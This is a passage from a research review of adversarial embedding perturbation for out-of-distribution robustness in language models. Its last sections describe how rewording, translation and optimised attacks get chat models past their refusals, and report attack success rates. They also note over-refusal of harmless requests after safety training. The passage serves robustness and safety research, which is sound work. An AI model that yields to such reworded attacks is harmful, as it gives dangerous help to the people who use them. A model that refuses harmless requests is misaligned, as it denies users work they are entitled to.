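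For each of five tasks, Yuan and colleagues chose one large, varied dataset for training and three others for testing. For toxic comments, for example, they trained on Civil Comments, which has 60,000 training examples and covers six kinds of toxicity. They used a model that turns texts into vectors to measure how similar the candidate test sets were to Civil Comments, and removed two that scored 76 and 80 out of 100. Two other candidates consisted of tweets, so they kept only Implicit Hate, where the abuse is less obvious. Finally, they dropped a dataset of forum posts because the fine-tuned model still classified 80% of it correctly. This left Implicit Hate, a set of machine-written statements called ToxiGen, and AdvCivil, which they made by adding typing errors and distracting sentences to existing comments.

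The other tasks were sentiment, entailment, question answering and named-entity recognition (finding names and sorting them into types such as person or place). The test data include tweets (SemEval), contracts (ContractNLI), legal documents (E-NER) and CNN articles (NewsQA). DynaSent, ANLI and AdvQA contain examples that people wrote or selected because earlier models got them wrong.

### FreeLB's scores on BOSS

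Yuan and colleagues compared standard fine-tuning with FreeLB and four other methods. The table gives the scores from the June 2023 version of their paper, which are accuracies for sentiment, toxicity and entailment, and F1 scores for the other two tasks.

| Task and training source | In-distribution, standard → FreeLB | OOD average, standard → FreeLB | Change on each test source |
|---|---|---|---|
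| Sentiment, Amazon reviews | 90.9 → 91.4 | 57.5 → 57.5 | DynaSent +0.6, SemEval −2.0, SST +1.5 |
| Toxicity, Civil Comments | 87.2 → 85.6 | 63.4 → 64.6 | AdvCivil +6.1, Implicit Hate −1.6, ToxiGen −0.9 |
| Entailment, MNLI | 89.4 → 89.8 | 45.5 → 46.9 | ANLI −0.1, ContractNLI +3.9, WANLI +0.3 |
| Named entities, Few-NERD | 79.9 → 80.1 | 54.2 → 55.1 | CoNLL −2.4, E-NER +2.8, WNUT +2.3 |
| Question answering, SQuAD | 93.1 → 93.5 | 50.8 → 51.9 | AdvQA −0.1, NewsQA +1.3, SearchQA +2.1 |

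FreeLB raised the score on nine of the fifteen test sources and lowered it on six. The average change was +0.9 points, with a standard error of about 0.6 if one treats the fifteen changes as independent. In-distribution scores did not change on average, so any gain seems specific to unfamiliar text. FreeLB also did better than the alternatives. Label smoothing, which trains a model to be less certain of its labels, lowered the OOD average by 0.2 points, and focal loss, which gives more weight to difficult examples, lowered it by 0.4. Yuan and colleagues call FreeLB the most effective method they tried, but conclude that none improves much on standard fine-tuning.

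Most of the average gain comes from two test sources, AdvCivil and ContractNLI. Without them, the gain falls to 0.3 points, and there are reasons to distrust both sources.

On AdvCivil, FreeLB classified 50 more of the 823 comments correctly. This shift consists largely of typing errors, so it is the most like a small perturbation, and a gain here would fit the theory. But FreeLB may simply have called more comments toxic. T0-3B, a larger model tested without fine-tuning, scored 10.6% on Civil Comments and 80.9% on AdvCivil, as one would expect if it labelled almost everything toxic and most AdvCivil comments are toxic. A model that labels too many comments toxic would therefore lose accuracy on Civil Comments and gain it on AdvCivil, as FreeLB did. Yuan and colleagues found the same trade-off across models trained without perturbations, with those that did better on Civil Comments doing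 worse on AdvCivil.

FreeLB still scored only 40.9% on ContractNLI, while two models without fine-tuning both scored 46.3%, presumably by giving every contract the same answer. Label smoothing and focal loss also raised the score by more than two points each, so part of FreeLB's gain probably reflects a low baseline.

### How much the baseline itself varies

Yuan and colleagues do not say how many times they trained each model, and their paper contains some inconsistencies. They describe the models as the base versions of T5 and DeBERTa, but the scores for standard fine-tuning are identical to those they list for the large versions. The four toxicity scores for data augmentation are identical to those for standard fine-tuning, which looks like a copying error. They also give two different scores for standard fine-tuning on AdvCivil, 57.5% and 50.7%.

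*SAFT* (Nguyen, Uhlich and colleagues, 2024) provides another baseline, from standard fine-tuning of T5-large and DeBERTa-large on the same twenty datasets. Its standard model scored 64.3% on AdvCivil, slightly above the 63.6% that FreeLB reached in the earlier study. Across all fifteen test sources, the two studies' standard scores differ by an average of 1.6 points in either direction, while FreeLB's scores differ from its own baseline by an average of 1.9 points. Some of the disagreement between the studies may come from different training settings, which FreeLB and its baseline may have shared. Even so, one run of each method on BOSS isn't enough to tell whether a change of one or two points on a particular dataset comes from the perturbations.

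### Rival methods on BOSS

SAFT, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, computes the loss gradient for every weight, averages it over the training data, and then trains only the small fraction of weights with the largest average gradients. It does not use perturbations. In the BOSS experiments, it trained 0.025% or 0.05% of the model's weights. The rest keep their pretrained values, so SAFT fits the retention view of transfer, as does LoRA, which also leaves the pretrained weights fixed.

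The next table shows the change in average OOD score relative to standard fine-tuning. FreeLB is compared with Yuan and colleagues' baseline, and LoRA and SAFT are compared with Nguyen and colleagues' baseline.

| Task | FreeLB | LoRA | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.0 | +1.6 | +2.1 |
| Toxicity | +1.2 | −0.5 | +1.4 |
| Entailment | +1.4 | +0.6 | +2.0 |
| Named entities | +0.9 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
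| Question answering | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| Average | +0.9 | +1.0 | +1.8 |

FreeLB and LoRA gained about the same, and SAFT gained twice as much. However, Nguyen and colleagues tried several fractions of trainable weights and reported the best OOD results, which favours SAFT. SAFT also lowered the in-distribution score on every task, by 1.5 points on average, while FreeLB left the average in-distribution score unchanged.

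SAFT's averages also obscure large differences between datasets. Its average gain on entailment comes entirely from ContractNLI, where accuracy rose from 38.8% to 57.4%. Accuracy fell from 37.2% to 30.3% on ANLI, below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels, and from 62.7% to 56.8% on WANLI. Large swings on hard shifts are therefore not unique to adversarial training.

### Which of the earlier shifts are still hard

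*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), another benchmark, keeps GLUE's training sets and adds fifteen test sets from other sources. It shows where standard fine-tuning leaves room for improvement, though it does not include adversarial fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned 19 pretrained models and hired people to label 1,000 examples from each test set. The annotators first saw a few examples from the original training source, to put them in a position similar to the models'. BERT-base averaged 82.1 on the original sources and 64.1 on the new ones. The table shows scores on the new sources for four of the eight tasks.

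| Task | BERT-base | Best of 19 models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (trained on SST-2) | 89.4 | 94.7 | 92.4 |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 70.9 | 77.6 | 84.1 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 67.7 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 17.7 | 37.9 | 59.0 |

BERT-base scores three points below humans on sentiment, and several larger models score above humans. Yi and colleagues found their firmest gains on this task. They didn't test grammaticality, which is far from solved.

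Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, go further and argue that researchers should stop using some popular pairs of training and test sets. They collected pairs from 177 papers published between 2020 and 2022, and kept the 101 whose training sets appeared most often. They fine-tuned 19 models of 60 million to 13 billion parameters on these training sets, with three seeds each. BERT was not among the models. On 14 pairs, at least one model scored above 90% on the training source and lost no more than three points on the new source. For most of these pairs, a small model was enough.

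In the experiment of Yi and colleagues, standard BERT-base dropped 3.5 points when trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, narrowly missing this criterion. The L2 version dropped 2.1 points and met it. A test pair that a newer model handles well can still show whether perturbations help BERT, but it is weaker evidence that they solve a current problem, because switching to a better pretrained model gives at least as large a gain.

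Gupta and colleagues also tested models on challenge sets, which researchers design to expose weaknesses. Their best sentiment model still scored 94.5% on IMDb reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment. Entailment models did much worse on their challenge sets, with a best score of 49.6% on the hardest part of ANLI. On HANS, the best models scored 98.9% on sentence pairs with the same words in a different order, but only about 70% on two other kinds of misleading pair. Entailment tasks would therefore provide better evidence about hard shifts than sentiment tasks.

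### Large gains in targeted adversarial training

*Targeted Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding* (Pereira, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports the most favourable results on entailment. Ordinary adversarial training moves the embeddings away from the correct label, but not towards any particular wrong label. The targeted version (TAT) picks a wrong label and moves the embeddings towards it, using a tally of the model's errors to pick the most confused labels more often. For example, standard BERT often predicts "neutral" when one sentence implies or contradicts the other, so TAT often perturbs such examples towards "neutral". It then penalises the change in the model's output, as SMART does.

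Pereira and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI with four methods and tested the models on other entailment datasets without further training. SciTail contains science questions, and MedNLI contains medical text. The "Output penalty" row gives results for their version of SMART's perturbation penalty, which omits SMART's restraint on weight updates.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | SNLI | SciTail | MedNLI |
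|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5 | 55.4 | 80.1 | 77.3 | 43.2 |
| FreeLB | 85.4 | 62.0 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 56.8 |
| Output penalty | 85.5 | 62.5 | 80.8 | 78.5 | 58.1 |
| TAT | 86.2 | 65.8 | 81.0 | 78.8 | 60.6 |

All three adversarial methods outperformed standard fine-tuning on every dataset. On SNLI and SciTail the gains were 0.4 to 1.5 points, about the same as on MNLI itself, so they may reflect a better model overall. The gains of 7 to 10 points on HANS and 14 to 17 points on MedNLI are far larger than any others in this literature.

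Pereira and colleagues give one score per method and do not report how much it varied between runs. McCoy and colleagues showed that HANS scores depend heavily on the random seed. On MedNLI, three separately trained models with perturbations all did much better than the standard one, which counts in favour of the perturbations. But all three comparisons use the same standard model, whose score of 43.2% is only ten points above guessing. If that run was unusually bad, all three gains are inflated. Repeating the standard run with a few more seeds would settle this and take little compute.

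The gains are also hard to explain because the perturbation is so small. Pereira and colleagues used an L-infinity radius of 0.00001, as in SMART. At this radius, the penalty may mostly discourage differences caused by dropout. If so, the direction of the perturbation would hardly matter, and TAT's lead over the untargeted penalty would need another explanation.

They also tested transfer across languages by fine-tuning XLM-R large, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, on English entailment examples and evaluating it on XNLI, which contains the same task in 15 languages. Compared with the published scores for standard fine-tuning, TAT raised accuracy by 0.2 points in English and by an average of 0.8 points in the other 14 languages. It made no difference in German and added 1.3 points in Urdu and 1.6 in Thai. The effect is small, but if TAT really helped transfer, one would expect a larger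 gain outside the training language. TAT's average gain was also larger than that of R3F, which uses random noise.

### Perturbation with and without other methods

Kim and colleagues provide the best-controlled evidence on the sceptical side. They compared fine-tuning methods for RoBERTa-large, with three seeds per method, and also added perturbations to several of them. Their own method, RoAST, perturbs embeddings and updates weights selectively. It scores each weight by its squared gradients during training and is more likely to update weights with high scores.

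The perturbations contributed little to RoAST's improvement on unfamiliar sentiment data. The table shows the OOD averages for each fine-tuning method, first without perturbations and then with them.

| Fine-tuning method | Five sentiment datasets | Seven entailment datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.79 → 91.75 | 64.31 → 64.23 |
| Penalty on leaving the pretrained weights | 92.15 → 91.89 | 65.04 → 65.20 |
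| New classification layer first, then all weights | 91.85 → 92.14 | 64.70 → 64.88 |
| Updating only the highest-scoring weights | 91.99 → 91.88 | – |

None of the seven changes exceeds 0.3 points, and their average is almost zero. The full version of RoAST did better than the method in the last row because it chooses the weights to update partly at random. When Kim and colleagues ignored the scores and chose the weights entirely at random, sentiment accuracy was 92.25%, almost as high as RoAST's 92.38%. On entailment, accuracy was 64.1% with random choice and 64.0% with RoAST, both slightly below standard fine-tuning.

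Perturbing the embeddings had no real effect on the model's average accuracy on other datasets, but it did help in other ways. Added to standard fine-tuning on SST-2, it raised accuracy on texts designed to fool models from 66.3% to 69.9%. It also cut the average gap between the model's confidence and its actual accuracy from 7.1 to 5.5 points.

One weakness of the experiment is its choice of radii. Kim and colleagues tried only 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.1 for the version with perturbations alone. Tests by Cohen and colleagues suggest that a tenfold change in an L-infinity radius can turn a gain into a loss, so hundredfold steps could easily miss the best value.

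### Replacing words instead of perturbing embeddings

Yoo and Qi's A2T (2021) replaces words in the training texts with similar words that raise the loss. The model therefore trains on real text, which may resemble a change of source more closely than shifted embeddings do. Yoo and Qi reported that A2T improved transfer between datasets. But when Altinisik and colleagues compared methods on BERT, A2T lowered accuracy on Yelp, while embedding perturbation with a label loss raised it.

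Swapping a few words for near-synonyms barely changes a text's length, subject or style, so realistic training examples may not resemble text from another source. Some substitutions also change the meaning but not the label, which would teach the model errors. Accuracy also fell on the training sources, which fits this explanation.

### The independent results side by side

The table compares these studies. The last two columns show the change from standard fine-tuning, in points, averaged over the test sets.

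| Study and method | Model | Trained on → tested on | Seeds | Standard OOD score | In-distribution change | OOD change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, FreeLB | T5, DeBERTa | 5 tasks → 15 datasets | no spread given | 54.3 | 0.0 | +0.9 |
| Pereira and colleagues, FreeLB | BERT-base | MNLI → 4 datasets | no spread given | 64.0 | +0.9 | +5.5 |
| Same, output penalty | BERT-base | MNLI → 4 datasets | no spread given | 64.0 | +1.0 | +6.0 |
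| Same, TAT | BERT-base | MNLI → 4 datasets | no spread given | 64.0 | +1.7 | +7.6 |
| Same, TAT | XLM-R large | English → 14 languages | no spread given | 80.3 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Kim and colleagues, perturbation alone | RoBERTa-large | SST-2 → 5 datasets | 3 | 91.8 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Same | RoBERTa-large | MNLI → 7 datasets | 3 | 64.3 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Same, FreeLB | RoBERTa-large | SST-2 → 5 datasets | 3 | 91.8 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
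| Same, FreeLB | RoBERTa-large | MNLI → 7 datasets | 3 | 64.3 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| Same, SMART | RoBERTa-large | SST-2 → 5 datasets | 3 | 91.8 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Same, SMART | RoBERTa-large | MNLI → 7 datasets | 3 | 64.3 | +0.8 | −1.0 |
| Same, RoAST | RoBERTa-large | SST-2 → 5 datasets | 3 | 91.8 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Same, RoAST | RoBERTa-large | MNLI → 7 datasets | 3 | 64.3 | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| Altinisik and colleagues, A2T | BERT | IMDb → Yelp | no spread given | 91.2 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
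| Same, A2T | BERT | MR → Yelp | no spread given | 87.1 | −1.7 | −3.5 |

FreeLB's average gain is positive in all three studies that tested it, across four pretrained models. This counts against the strong sceptical view that perturbations never help on hard shifts. But the only large average gain comes from HANS and MedNLI, in a study without repeated runs. The evidence for penalties on output changes is contradictory. They raised scores by 6 points with BERT-base, but SMART lowered them by 1 point with RoBERTa-large after training on the same dataset.

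### Why the results differ

Some hard shifts change what the labels mean, and making a model more stable around its training texts cannot correct for that. For sentiment in BOSS, Yuan and colleagues labelled three-star Amazon reviews as neutral. Such reviews often mix praise with complaints, whereas a neutral tweet may announce a concert. A model that has learned the Amazon convention perfectly will still misjudge many tweets, and FreeLB lost two points on the tweets. The named-entity datasets have a similar problem, because each uses its own set of entity types and researchers have to match them by hand.

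Other shifts require abilities that the model did not need for its training data. The first sentence in an MNLI example averages about 20 words, whereas a model tested on ContractNLI has to read a contract of about 1,700 words. If the program cuts the input at 512 word pieces, a common limit for BERT-style models, the clause needed to answer the question will often be missing.

Adversarial training is more promising against misleading cues, such as the word overlap that HANS exposes. An adversarial perturbation can weaken the evidence from shared words, so a model trained to resist it may learn to use other evidence too. This would explain the large gains on HANS. However, not every misleading cue consists of a few influential words. ANLI also contains examples that exploit models' weaknesses, and FreeLB made no difference there.

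Yuan and colleagues also varied model size, the amount of data and the length of training, and found that the relation between in-distribution and OOD scores differs by task even without perturbations. On question answering, OOD scores rose slowly at first, but once the SQuAD score was high, a small further gain on SQuAD came with a much larger OOD gain. This change was sharpest for SearchQA. FreeLB gained 0.4 points on SQuAD and 2.1 on SearchQA, which could reflect the same pattern rather than a special effect of perturbing the embeddings. On entailment, OOD scores first fell and then rose as MNLI scores improved, perhaps because models learn to count shared words before they learn the task properly. A method that slightly improves the MNLI score could therefore help or hurt transfer, depending on how good the model already is.

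The choice of pretrained model also affects OOD performance. In Yang and colleagues' tests, moving from BERT-base to RoBERTa-large raised the OOD score from 70.9 to 77.3 after training on MNLI, and from 59.5 to 77.8 after training on the small entailment set RTE. Perturbations may help BERT-base with weaknesses that RoBERTa-large doesn't have, which would reconcile Pereira and colleagues' results with those of Kim and colleagues. But the two groups used mostly different test sets, which could also explain the disagreement. On BOSS, replacing T5-large with the 3-billion-parameter T5 raised the OOD average by 2.8 points on the four tasks other than named-entity recognition, about three times FreeLB's gain on the same tasks.

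Finally, the results depend on how researchers choose the settings. Kim and colleagues chose them by accuracy on held-out text from the training source, which avoids tuning on the test data but gives little guidance about transfer. For models trained on SST-2, the best and worst of their 14 methods differed by only 0.6 points on the 872 held-out reviews, or about five reviews. SMART nearly matched the best method on these reviews, yet it scored below standard fine-tuning on the other sentiment datasets. The radius that looks best on SST-2 may therefore work poorly on unfamiliar text, and badly chosen radii could explain some of the null results.

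## Whether the result carries over to larger generative models

BERT gives a probability for each label, whereas a generative model produces its answer one token at a time. The generative models in the studies below have 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, compared with 110 million for BERT-base. Some researchers add random noise to these models' embeddings to get better answers to ordinary requests, and others use adversarial perturbations of the embeddings to teach the models to refuse harmful requests.

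Yi and colleagues trained a model with adversarial perturbations on one genre and measured its accuracy on another. No published study seems to have repeated this experiment with larger generative models. The closest is the FreeLB test on BOSS with T5-large, which generates its answers as text but has fewer than a billion parameters, so the evidence on larger models is indirect.

### Random noise in instruction tuning

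Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on requests paired with good answers. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, added random noise to the embeddings at this stage. For a text of *L* tokens with *d* coordinates each, the program draws *Ld* random numbers between −1 and 1 and multiplies them all by

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}}$$

This noise is FreeLB's random starting point at a radius of α, without the inner steps that follow, so its total length is about the same in every text. It adds almost no computation to standard fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues tried α values of 5, 10 and 15. In a sample of training texts, every shifted embedding stayed closest to its own token, even at the largest value.

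They measured the effect with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of an older OpenAI model. The table shows the percentage of requests for which GPT-4 preferred the answer from LLaMA-2-7B after LLaMA-2-7B was tuned on each of four datasets.

| Tuned on | Standard | NEFTune |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.8 | 64.7 |
| Evol-Instruct | 70.3 | 79.6 |
| ShareGPT | 68.7 | 76.3 |
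| OpenPlatypus | 62.0 | 70.6 |

Scores on four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning did not change, so the noise seems to affect the model's way of answering more than its knowledge.

Longer answers explain part of the gain, but not all of it. Adding the noise while tuning on Alpaca made answers almost three times as long, and both people and AI judges tend to prefer longer answers. When Jain and colleagues asked a standard LLaMA-1 model for long and comprehensive answers, its win rate rose from 32.4% to 48.0%, about half the way to NEFTune's 62.0%. Forcing the model to write as much as the NEFTune version raised the win rate only to 38.6%.

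GPT-4 may also exaggerate the difference. The researchers compared 140 pairs of answers themselves and preferred NEFTune in 75% of the pairs that were not ties, while GPT-4's figure for the same pairs was 93%. They also chose α for each dataset by AlpacaEval score, with ChatGPT as the judge, which favours NEFTune somewhat.

Their explanation is a form of the retention view. They think noise stops the model from fitting the exact wording, format and length of the tuning data, so it keeps more of what it learned in pretraining. In support, the model tuned on Alpaca with noise had a higher loss on Alpaca than the one tuned without it, but a slightly lower loss on Evol-Instruct, another instruction dataset. They say they have no conclusive explanation.

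Jain and colleagues also compared NEFTune's random noise with FreeLB, using LLaMA-1-7B and Evol-Instruct. ChatGPT judged the outputs, and the win rate was 62.3% for standard tuning, 63.5% for FreeLB and 67.5% for NEFTune. With 805 requests, each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so FreeLB's gain over standard tuning could easily be chance. The adversarial steps brought no benefit over random noise here, although random noise of the same length has a much weaker effect on the loss.

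### Later checks of NEFTune

*SymNoise* (2023) reports a win rate of 69.0% on the Alpaca test for a variant with symmetric noise. It takes its figures for standard tuning and NEFTune from Jain and colleagues, so it doesn't confirm them. *Ambient LLMs* (2026) reran NEFTune on a more recent model, OLMo-3-7B, and overall benchmark performance changed by only +0.1%, +0.8% and +0.2% at the three noise levels. These benchmarks seem to mark each item right or wrong, so the result is consistent with the unchanged multiple-choice scores in the original study but provides little evidence about the win rates.

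Cohen and colleagues compared random and adversarial perturbations on question answering, with LoRA and only 200 training examples.

| Training | SQuAD, exact match (LLaMA-3.2-1B) | TweetQA, F1 (LLaMA-2-7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.9 | 68.1 |
| NEFTune | 59.7 | 69.3 |
| FreeLB | 57.0 | 76.6 |
| SMART | 52.6 | 66.7 |
| Reworded texts | 59.8 | 80.8 |

FreeLB lost two points on one dataset and gained more than eight on the other. Cohen and colleagues found their own embedding perturbations less effective on generative tasks. They instead had GPT-5.2 reword each text several ways, and trained on the version with the highest loss. This method did best on both datasets, but the test questions came from the same source as the training data.

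### Noise and transfer to unfamiliar text

In *Learning Perturbations to Extrapolate Your LLM*, Cen, Gu and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing generalisation across genres. They trained three generative models on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and tested them on other kinds of text. They measured perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about each next token. A perplexity of 100 is equivalent to choosing among 100 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Each cell gives the figures for standard training, NEFTune and their method.

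| Test text | OPT | Qwen3 | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (training source) | 145 / 150 / 129 | 97 / 95 / 73 | 78 / 77 / 76 |
| Web pages | 226 / 204 / 104 | 156 / 129 / 99 | 110 / 68 / 66 |
| Stories | 164 / 160 / 121 | 120 / 113 / 93 | 101 / 102 / 97 |
| Program code | 602 / 464 / 289 | 40 / 27 / 22 | 55 / 26 / 28 |
| German | 604 / 491 / 235 | 174 / 127 / 117 | 189 / 131 / 127 |

NEFTune lowered perplexity in 11 of the 12 comparisons on unfamiliar text, often by a quarter or more, and hardly changed it on WikiText-2. Yi and colleagues found a similar pattern on sentiment and entailment tasks, where out-of-distribution scores rose and in-distribution scores stayed about the same.

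But neither method uses an adversary. Cen and colleagues train a small network jointly with the language model to produce perturbations that improve the predictions. Regularisation or retention is therefore a more likely explanation of the gains than worst-case robustness. GPT-Neo's output after standard training points to retention in particular. When the model continued a German text, it inserted "@-@", WikiText's code for a hyphen. The training had apparently carried this formatting over into German, where it makes no sense.

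Replacing and rearranging words, by contrast, made perplexity worse in 11 of the 12 comparisons, much as A2T lowered BERT's accuracy on Yelp. Perplexity also does not directly measure task accuracy. The word overlap between OPT's continuations of web pages and the real ones rose only from 0.362 to 0.365 with NEFTune.

### Adversarial perturbations for refusing harmful requests

Adversarial perturbation of embeddings now serves mainly to make chat models refuse harmful requests even when someone alters the wording to get around the refusal. Let *x* be a harmful request, *y* a harmful answer and *r* a refusal. The usual objective is roughly

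$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\big(\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(r\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big]+\lambda\,K(\theta)$$

The inner steps adjust the perturbation to favour the harmful answer over the refusal as much as possible, and the weight update then trains the model to favour the refusal. The term *K* penalises changes in the model's answers to ordinary requests, because the model could otherwise learn to refuse everything.

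With BERT, the perturbation has to be small enough for the original label to remain correct. When a generative model is trained to avoid harmful answers, it matters less whether the perturbed request keeps its meaning, since the model should not give a harmful answer in either case. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) set no effective limit on the radius and restricted the perturbation only through the number of inner steps, 20 or 40.

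### Why reworded requests still succeed

Hu and colleagues report that models trained this way still give harmful answers to requests that are simply reworded or translated. For translation, they rely on earlier studies. Their own experiments tested rewordings from a diffusion language model, which can generate many different requests for a given answer.

They distinguish two sources of error. The inner steps may fail to find the worst perturbation near a training text, and the training texts may cover the range of real requests too thinly. Adversarial training addresses only the first, so they also add generated requests to the training data and perturb the embeddings of those as well. They generated 1,000 candidates for each of 100 harmful behaviours and kept the 16 that worked best against the original model.

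The table shows the percentage of 100 other harmful requests for which an attack succeeded. "Any attack" covers rewording and four other methods.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, reworded | Llama-3-8B, any attack | Qwen2.5-14B, reworded | Qwen2.5-14B, any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 88 | 88 | 92 | 93 |
| Generated requests | 23 | 88 | – | – |
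| Both | 32 | 36 | 14 | 18 |

Embedding perturbations alone did little against rewording but helped against other attacks, cutting the success rate of one that optimises the text against Llama from 39% to 4%. Generated requests alone worked at least as well against rewording as generated requests combined with perturbations, so the protection against rewording came from the generated requests.

The number and quality of the generated texts mattered too. As the number of generated requests per behaviour rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of rewording on Llama fell from 54% to 22%. When the 16 least effective candidates replaced the 16 best, the success rate was 61%.

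Hu and colleagues also prove that the average worst-case loss on real requests differs from that on generated ones by at most 2*M* times the average total variation distance between the two distributions, where *M* is the upper limit on the size of the loss. This bound helps only if the generated requests closely match real ones, and Hu and colleagues do not measure that distance. The bound on adversarial pretraining by Yi and colleagues has a similar form and weakness.

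A retest partly supports the remedy. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, attacked the released models again and found that rewording had success rates of only 15% on Llama and 11% on Qwen. But the rates were 47% and 44% when success by any of the attacks counted, mainly because one of the other attacks did much better than in the original test. The trained Qwen model had also learned a very narrow response, giving the same sentence in 99.7% of 100,000 sampled answers. It answered only 50% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, down from 84% before the training.

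### Giving more weight to difficult examples

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, respond to the remaining failures by changing the average over training examples. Their method, WARDEN, gives each perturbed example a weight proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\text{loss}}{\lambda+\kappa}\right)$$

where λ adapts during training and κ is a fixed constant. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, a denominator of 1 gives the second one 88% of the weight, and a denominator of 10 gives it 55%.

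This also protects against a worst-case distribution, but from a different set than in the theory of Yi and colleagues, whose Wasserstein ball includes distributions with changed texts. Zhang and colleagues limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the training data, so their worst case can only reweight existing examples. The perturbations therefore still have to supply all the variation around each request.

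On Mistral-7B, WARDEN lowered the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 10.0% to 5.6%. Almost all of the drop came from one automated attack, whose success rate fell from 32.5% to 17.5%. The rate for prompts that people had written to get around refusals stayed at 2.5%. With a weaker base method, the average fell from 44.1% to 20.6% and the rate for human-written prompts fell from 29% to 7.5%. The tests used only 40 harmful requests.

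Stronger weighting sometimes made models refuse too often. In one version of Llama-3-8B, the average attack success rate fell from 6.3% to zero, but the score on 40 simple harmless requests dropped from 100% to 65%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives no guarantee against attacks that differ substantially from those in training.

### What refusal can reveal about accuracy across genres

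These studies measure whether a model still refuses a request after it is reworded, whereas Yi and colleagues measured whether BERT correctly labels text from a new source. Both uses of adversarial training rely on the assumption that a model that is stable around its training texts will also be stable on new ones. The distances between BERT's word embeddings already gave reason to doubt this assumption, and the rewording results test it more directly in generative models.

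They are also a much harsher test than an OOD score. Hu and colleagues tried 1,024 rewordings of each request and counted a success if any one of them worked. If every rewording had the same independent chance, each would need to work only 0.2% of the time to produce a success rate of 88%. This is only a rough guide, because some requests are easier to reword than others, but a model could fail the test and still handle the vast majority of rewordings correctly. An OOD score is an average over texts that nobody chose to defeat the model. The failures are therefore strong evidence against a worst-case guarantee, but much weaker evidence against a gain of one or two points in average accuracy.

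Adversarial training for refusal also did not bring the gains on ordinary tasks that BERT had shown. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, Llama scored 63.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, after training with perturbed embeddings, compared with 63.8% before. The training objective penalises changes in how the model handles ordinary requests, so it does little to encourage improvement on them.

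### Whether adversarial and OOD robustness go together

Surveys differ on whether the result carries over to larger models. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) treats resistance to adversarial inputs and OOD generalisation as separate properties that may conflict. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, still list adversarial training among the methods for improving OOD generalisation in large models, and give FreeLB as an example.

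In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) measured how the two kinds of robustness were related in three generative models. They tested the models on two sets of adversarially altered inputs and on two sets, product reviews and medical diagnoses, that they assumed were unfamiliar to the models. The two kinds of score had almost no correlation for Llama-2-7B, a negative correlation for Llama-2-13B and a positive one for Mixtral.

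The study compared each model's normal performance with its performance under two prompting methods, without retraining the models. One method was meant to clean up adversarial inputs and the other to rewrite unfamiliar ones. Each correlation is therefore calculated from only three settings. The method for adversarial inputs also often failed to improve performance on them. On one of the adversarial sets, it lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 61.5% for Llama-2-7B and from 77.4% to 58.3% for Llama-2-13B, and raised it only for Mixtral. The differences between the correlations may reflect how well each model follows such prompts more than they reflect the two kinds of robustness.

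*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that larger models tolerate larger distribution shifts. It analyses models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, when the test tasks may come from anywhere in a Wasserstein ball. The largest shift a model can tolerate grows with the square root of its capacity, measured by the dimension of its attention heads. The number of extra examples the model needs grows with the square of the shift. The analysis covers learning without weight updates, so it doesn't predict whether perturbing embeddings during fine-tuning would help a larger model more or less than it helped BERT.
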